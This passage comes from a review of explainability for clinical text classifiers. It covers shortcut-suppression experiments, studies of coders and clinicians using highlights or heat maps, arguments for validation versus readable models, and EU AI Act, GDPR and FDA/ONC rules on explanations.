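The later layers then train on the altered numbers. Anything the autoencoder doesn't capture passes through unchanged, which protects clinical information but could also leave part of a shortcut in place.

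After training, each remaining feature gets a score for its effect on a prediction:

$$A_j(x)=\sum_t z_{t,j}\,\langle\nabla_t s(x),\,w_j\rangle,$$

where $s(x)$ is the raw score for death and $\nabla_t s(x)$ is its gradient at token $t$. This is input-times-gradient applied to concepts instead of words. If a feature has an activation of 2 on one token, and each unit in its direction raises the score by 0.05, its attribution is +0.10. Mu and Chen compared these values with the effect of actually removing each feature in 30 notes. The rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.976), but the sizes were off by 38% on average.

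They also tested the models on 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III, without further training. The table shows two of their configurations:

| Model | Test notes | F1, ordinary training | F1, with suppression | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | MIMIC-IV | 0.260 | 0.296 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | MIMIC-III | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
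| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | MIMIC-IV | 0.203 | 0.323 | 0.856 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | MIMIC-III | 0.222 | 0.331 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

Suppression raised Clinical-Longformer's F1 sharply but lowered its AUC slightly, so the model did not get better at ranking patients by risk. F1 rose mostly because the probabilities became more realistic, which matters when the model flags every patient above a fixed threshold of 0.5. When Mu and Chen chose the best threshold for each model, none of the eight improvements they tested on MIMIC-IV was statistically significant. Deleting the artefacts from the text before training gave ClinicalBERT an AUC of 0.855, almost as good as suppression, but made Clinical-Longformer worse.

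The older notes are also a weak test of whether the method removes local shortcuts. They differ in period, templates and software, but they come from the same hospital. Mu and Chen don't regard this as a test of distribution shift. They had also trained the autoencoders partly on MIMIC-III notes.

The list of influential concepts also needs checking. One feature that raised the predicted risk of death is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but its example passage, "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", looks like standard advice on when to call a doctor. Another responds to a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. The filter may therefore have missed some template text, which was then given a medical label. Deleting the discharge instructions and rerunning the model would show whether this happened. No clinician checked the labels, and Mu and Chen recommend that experts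 do so before anyone uses the method in care.

### Medical coders with and without highlights

The basic question for coders is whether seeing the evidence improves their work. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings and did not test anyone's coding, though it is often cited on this question. Six professional coders and two people with no coding experience judged snippets for 3,813 predicted codes. Each code had one snippet from the model's attention and one from a simpler model trained to imitate the original model.

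| Source of the snippet | Professionals who... rated it informative | Lay raters rated it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Simpler model | 9.4% | 57.3% |

The lay raters accepted more than half of the snippets from the simpler model, while the professionals rejected over 90% of them. People who know less about coding seem more easily satisfied by a medical-sounding passage, and they are also the most likely to need help. The study doesn't show whether either group would have accepted a wrong code.

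*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of coding clinical records. Nine coders at a Chinese hospital coded the same ten records. Some worked manually, some saw only the model's suggested codes, and some used a full system with heat maps, similar past cases and an adjustable threshold. With either kind of help, coders took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than by hand. The full system was slightly slower than suggestions alone but gave higher precision and recall. Senior coders who used it reached 0.95 on both.

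With about three coders in each condition, one unusually good coder could account for much of the difference. The coders who saw heat maps also had the other tools, so the effect of the heat maps alone is unknown. Interns gained the most from the full system. Their recall was 0.26 higher and their precision 0.25 higher than those of interns working by hand, but they still did worse than the model alone. They must have rejected some correct suggestions or added errors of their own, and the heat maps did not prevent this.

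*MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a similar comparison on 100 Chinese records, with two novices and two coders of intermediate experience. Novices who saw suggested codes with evidence were 8.65% more accurate than when they worked alone, and 6.66% more accurate than when they saw another model's suggestions without evidence. Because the suggestions came from different models, the 6.66% gain could be due to better codes rather than the evidence. The system also marks some codes as "fully supported" so that coders can skip the rest of the record. This saves time, but reading the rest of the record is the step most likely to reveal that a marked code is wrong.

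Much of the time saved may come from the suggestions themselves. *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2024) reports a crossover trial in which 15 coders in Norway and Sweden were given 20 notes each. The tool suggested five to seven codes per passage, with no highlights. It reduced the median time by 123 seconds (46%) on long notes but made no significant difference on short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but neither gain was significant.

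None of these four studies reports how often coders accepted wrong codes with and without an explanation, which a hospital needs to know if it relies on coders to catch the model's mistakes.

### Clinicians and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the main test of whether explanations protect users, though it used chest X-rays rather than highlighted text. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the study randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat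 maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which some models were reasonably accurate and researchers had deliberately biased others, for example to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Accurate predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not significantly help clinicians recover, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

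Bad advice therefore reduced accuracy much more than good advice improved it. If the same figures held in practice, and heat maps did not reduce the loss from biased advice, a model with heat maps would lower overall accuracy once more than about 28% of its advice was biased in this way. The heat maps themselves added only 1.5 points when the model was accurate.

Highlighted text might expose errors better than these heat maps did. To see the fault in one of the heat maps, a clinician had to notice that it marked bone, realise that the model was detecting low bone density, and connect this with age. A highlight on "82-year-old" would make the same fault obvious. But many text shortcuts are harder to spot, and a biased model's highlights may also include real symptoms. A version of this trial with clinical notes would show whether text explanations protect users better.

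### Why other trials look better

Some trials have found that explanations improve accuracy, but in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice participants saw was correct. Anything that makes people agree with correct advice will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the advice is right. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have made performance worse.

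Explanations don't always improve people's accuracy, even when the AI's predictions do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change to alter the prediction. They reported more understanding and trust, but trust is useful only if people trust the model less when it is wrong.

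Average accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 codes, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right codes that coders accept | 810 of 900 | 864 of 900 |
| Wrong codes that coders reject | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct decisions in total | 87.0% | 89.4% |

In this invented example, the highlights make coders more willing to accept every suggestion. Accuracy improves by 2.4 points because most suggestions are right, but the coders catch half as many errors. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy would count this as a success.

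A useful trial for text would therefore include plenty of wrong advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* has a suitable design, although it tested no explanations. Twenty-two doctors read 16 written cases, and the AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight. Researchers could add highlights for a random half of the participants. They could also borrow a control from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which showed clinicians explanations with the scores shuffled among the features, without telling them. If doctors respond the same way to shuffled and real highlights, the content of the explanation isn't helping them.

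Such a trial would have to be larger than most so far. Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% in how often people accept wrong advice takes about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. If each person sees eight wrong cases, that is about 45 people per condition, and more if some people are consistently more trusting than others. A hospital that already uses a coding model could collect similar data by adding codes known to be wrong to its coders' practice records and counting how many they accept with the highlights on and off.

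## Should explanations be required before deployment?

Attributions have helped developers find shortcuts that models had learned, but trials provide little evidence that heat maps protect clinicians from bad advice. A law requiring explanations would therefore serve some purposes better than others. Supporters of such a law usually cite safety, which involves several tasks that need different kinds of explanation.

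### What each safety reason needs

A clinician or billing coder checking a single label needs to see the passage in the record that supports it, or to learn that there isn't one. An attribution can point to that passage, and so can a separate model that searches the record for evidence. Neither helps when the classifier fails to assign a label such as a suicide-risk flag, because nobody will open an explanation for a flag that isn't there.

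To find a classifier's shortcuts before release, developers need to pool faithful explanations over many notes, then edit the notes and see how the predictions change. Attributions can supply the list of suspicious phrases to edit. This is the best safety reason for using attributions, but it supports a duty on the developer to run these tests, which doesn't require any clinician to look at a heat map. The developer could give the list, the edits and their effects to a regulator or to the hospital that buys the system.

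Assigning responsibility for an error takes information that attributions don't provide. Suppose the pneumonia classifier that relies on "Ward 7B" misses a patient after the hospital moves its pneumonia beds to another ward. Attributions can show that the classifier depends on the ward's name, but not whether the fault lies with the developer who left ward names in the training data, the hospital that moved the beds without retesting the classifier, or the doctor who trusted its output. Deciding who is at fault requires the contract, the instructions for use, the test results and a record of who saw what. An explanation on the screen could even shift blame unfairly onto the doctor, because the vendor can argue that the reason for the output was in plain view.

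A patient may also want to contest a decision, for example when a classifier has ranked a referral as routine and the appointment is months away. The patient needs to know that software played a part, which facts it used and what would have changed the result. An attribution could expose a wrong fact, such as a diagnosis copied from another patient's record, but the hospital has to correct the record and run the classifier again to find out whether the mistake affected the result. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability don't accommodate patients' interests. In earlier work on contesting AI diagnoses, they wanted patients to have information about the system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and how software and staff divided the work. Word scores provide only some of the information about data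 use and none of the rest.

Investigators who look into harm afterwards have to reproduce the prediction, so they need the exact text, the model version, the settings, the output and a note of what staff did next. They can then compute attributions months later and compare several methods. A saved heat map is nearly useless without these records because nobody can check it.

Counting decisions can reveal a lot without attributions. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that human reviewers raised the share to 84%, which means the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. An attribution could help only with the next step, which is to learn what the rejected requests had in common.

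### The case for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam cautioned against requiring explanations before AI is used in clinics in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). Their main concern is decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows which part of the input mattered but not why, and doctors are likely to assume it mattered for the reason they would have had themselves.

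Suppose a suicide-risk model highlights "lives alone". A psychiatrist will probably assume the model treats the phrase as a sign of isolation, but it may have learned that the phrase comes from a form that social workers fill in only for patients already in crisis. The highlight is faithful because the model did use those words, yet it leaves the psychiatrist with a false belief about the model. Better attribution methods would not fix this. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should focus on testing models thoroughly, both on data like the training data and on patients from elsewhere, because that shows more directly whether a model is safe to use.

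Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) add in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that, with a post-hoc explanation, the opaque model still makes the prediction and a second calculation produces the explanation. Users who read the explanation feel they understand the model better when they may not. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that the researchers call this "ersatz understanding". The researchers also object that such explanations lack robustness and do little for accountability.

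The objection that an explanation comes from a second calculation applies more to LIME than to occlusion, because occlusion scores accurately describe the model itself. A reader can still misunderstand an accurate score, as the psychiatrist did.

The philosopher Alex John London compared AI with drugs in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. They rely on evidence that patients do better. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. In the 1980s, they gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but a randomised trial found that two of them increased deaths.

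On this view, requiring explanations could make patients less safe. A vendor could add a heat map to a poorly tested model, and the hospital might accept the heat map as a safeguard. Spending on the display also leaves less money for testing.

### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agreed in 2019 that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but she concluded that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. She argued that an explanation that matched the model in every case could simply replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some patients, and the reader can't tell which ones. She also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables.

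Rudin suggested two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

Medical text is a hard case for her position. The transformer outperformed a linear model by a large margin on Norwegian patients' comments but by a small one on German care assessments, and nobody can know the difference for a new task without measuring it. The milder rule would therefore be useful for text too. It would require little work from a developer, and a hospital would learn how much accuracy it gains by accepting a model that people can't read.

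A readable model could also lead to better patient outcomes than a more accurate one if it helped clinicians recognize when to overrule it. That is a claim about clinicians' behavior, so it needs testing in a trial, just as the claims for heat maps do. A linear model with 50,000 word weights may also not be readable in practice.

### How defenders of explanations reply

Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explanations out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medical ethics, including patients' autonomy. A doctor who disagrees with a system needs a way to decide which of them is right, and must be able to discuss the recommendation with the patient. Two years later, Amann and another group of colleagues took a less categorical position, arguing that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the users, how well researchers have validated the system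 and its role in the decision.

The argument about disagreement depends on explanations helping doctors tell good advice from bad. In the largest test of this, which used deliberately biased models and chest X-rays, explanations did not help. Nobody has shown that the argument holds for text, though it may, because a doctor can check a highlighted sentence against the patient.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of the critics' concerns about reliability, but argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of these systems.

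One gap in validation is that average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose a classifier is right for about 90% of patients, and a shortcut adds errors for half of a group that makes up 2% of them. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. A validation study with 1,000 notes measures accuracy to within about 1.9 points either way, so it could easily miss the loss. Researchers could test the group separately, but only if they knew which group it was, and they might learn that from a pooled list of top phrases.

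The comparison with drugs also has limits. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a text classifier's input changes whenever a hospital rewrites a template, renames a ward or buys new record software, and the vendor may update the model itself. A good trial result therefore becomes outdated sooner for a classifier than for a drug, so testing has to continue.

The best example for defenders of requiring explanations is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk, since tests on held-out patients could not expose the fault. A trial in which doctors followed the model could have exposed it, but only by sending patients with asthma home, so looking inside the model first was clearly safer.

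These replies make a good case for requiring developers to examine a model before release, but a much weaker one for requiring an explanation with every prediction, which is the kind of rule Ghassemi and colleagues oppose.

### What EU law requires

The main EU and US federal rules do not require word-level attributions. Researchers, including Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, often cite the EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as reasons for developing post-hoc explanations. Both laws give some support to explanations in general, but they do not specify what form they should take.

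The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical text classifier can be high-risk either because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer must therefore document an explanation feature if the system has one, but the article doesn't explicitly require every system to have one.

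Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one thing that may help them. A hospital could meet the requirement with attributions, but also with evidence spans, good training or a readable model.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation. If a decision based on a system's output significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the system's role and the decision's main elements. An account such as "we ranked your referral as routine because it mentions no bleeding or weight loss" would fit this wording better than a list of token scores. But Article 86 applies only to the uses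 listed in Annex III, so it doesn't cover patients affected by software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and organisations using these systems must generally hold the logs for at least six months. The logs may be more useful for investigating harm than any duty to explain, although six months is short when a missed diagnosis can take years to discover.

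The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a regulation that was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The date from which a patient could rely on Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a separate chapter of the Act.

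Article 15 of the GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to learn the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, because the customer couldn't understand it. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

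By that standard, a table of SHAP values would probably fail unless someone put it into plain words. A statement of what would have changed the result fits the ruling better.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The same court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A hospital whose staff almost always follow a classifier might be in a similar position, but neither case was about healthcare.

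### What US law requires

The US gives companies an incentive to explain their software but doesn't require them to. A 2016 statute exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

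Text classifiers can meet these conditions more easily than image classifiers. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration on 29 January 2026, treats a radiologist's written report as medical information, while software that analyses the scan itself remains a device.

To satisfy the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, its inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA says professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Highlighted words could help with that, but they are only a small part of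 what the FDA recommends. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may use other approaches.

FDA regulates software that supports urgent decisions, however good its explanations are, because it assumes that the professional won't have time to review them. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

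Software that fails the test can still reach the market as a device, and it doesn't have to be interpretable. Babic and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a substantial share of the AI devices FDA had cleared or approved were black boxes. A company can sometimes avoid device regulation by showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation, which gives it a reason to produce explanations that look convincing, whether or not they are faithful. FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet this condition. Such testing can show that clinicians understand an explanation, but not that the explanation reflects how the model works.

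A second set of US rules covers the software that holds health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and most hospitals use certified products. Until 28 December 2026, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with a certified product must make many facts about the tool available. *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists these facts, which include the tool's intended use, its known risks, how well the training data represent different groups, its validity in outside data, and how often the developer updates it. The developer must also analyse risks in eight areas, one of which is intelligibility. These requirements cover the tool as a whole rather than explanations of individual predictions.

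National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that a new ONC rule, HTI-5, removes both the list and the duty to manage risks. ONC's reasons included the burden on developers and how rarely clinicians opened the information during care. Nonalgorithmic replies that the people who needed the information were those who buy AI tools for hospitals and check that they are safe, and that clinicians were never its main readers.

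That reply is convincing, and it applies to attributions too. Evidence that a doctor ignores on a night shift may be what a safety committee needs before it approves a system. Hospitals will now have to ask for this evidence in their contracts. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that this leaves them to vet AI, and ONC may return to the subject in its next rule.

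### Three deployments

Consider a dashboard that shows the sentiment of patients' reviews, a model that suggests ICD codes for a human coder to approve, and a model that reads notes and flags patients at risk of suicide. The three positions would ask for different things in each case:

| Position | Review dashboard | ICD coder with human sign-off | Suicide-risk flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation first | Compare the labels with a hand-labelled sample of local comments | Count the wrong codes that remain after sign-off | Run a trial that measures what happens to patients |
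| Readable models | Report how a word-count model performs on the same comments | Use a model that can assign a code only by marking supporting text | Use a short list of weighted risk factors unless a black box is clearly better |
| Explanations required | Let managers see which phrases lowered a clinic's score | Show evidence for every suggested code | Show clinicians the passages behind each flag, and give patients reasons |

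Validation should be enough for the dashboard in most cases. A manager who doubts a label can read the comment, which is usually a few sentences long, so the dashboard should link each label to its comment. The developer should also test how the classifier handles topic words such as "cancer" and "pain", since a classifier that treats them as complaints would put oncology and pain clinics at a disadvantage.

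The stakes are higher if managers use the dashboard to judge individual doctors, some of whom may have only ten comments. Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that evaluate workers' performance, so this use could make an otherwise harmless dashboard high-risk in the EU. A doctor who faced consequences because of the score would then have a good claim to an explanation. The most useful explanation would be the comments, with the model's label for each.

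The case for requiring evidence with each prediction is strongest for the ICD coding model, because the justification for a code should be in the record. The hospital should require the passage offered as evidence for the code, whether or not the model used it to make the prediction. A human coder can then read the passage and decide whether it supports the code. The tagger trained on Gemini's annotations is one example of a model built around such evidence.

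Human sign-off is a safeguard only if coders reject wrong codes, so the hospital should test whether they do and keep a log of the codes they change. The law imposes few further requirements. US law excludes billing software from the definition of a medical device, and a tool used only for billing probably wouldn't be high-risk under EU law.

A suicide-risk flag is harder to check, because it is a prediction and no passage in the notes can show that it is right. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide within three months. A model that flags 80% of those patients and 10% of the others would produce 40 correct flags and 995 false alarms, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong. Many of the falsely flagged patients would have real risk factors in their notes, such as a past overdose or a recent bereavement. Their highlights would look just as reasonable as those for the 40 correctly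 flagged patients, so a clinician couldn't use the highlights to tell the two groups apart.

The decision to deploy this system therefore has to depend mainly on validation. Testing accuracy isn't enough, because a flag can lead to unwanted observation or detention as well as extra support, and a missing flag can falsely reassure staff. Only a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the flag can show whether it does more good than harm. Before the trial, the developer should use attributions and edits to look for shortcuts, such as the name of a crisis team or the wording of a form that staff complete only after someone has recognised the danger. The hospital should also test how well a short list of risk factors performs on the same patients. If the list does almost as well as the classifier, Rudin's position is the better one, because staff could see every factor and its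 weight.

In the US, the exemption from device rules would probably not cover a flag that warns of a suicide attempt within hours. A flag that estimates risk over the next year might qualify if clinicians could review its basis. In the EU, the flag would probably count as a medical device and be subject to high-risk duties from August 2028. Patients might have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act unless staff used the flag for emergency triage, and the GDPR would help them only if staff relied heavily on the flag.

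A hospital shouldn't wait for a court to settle the question. If a patient says that the overdose in the notes happened to someone else, staff should correct the record, run the model again and tell the patient whether the model still flags them.
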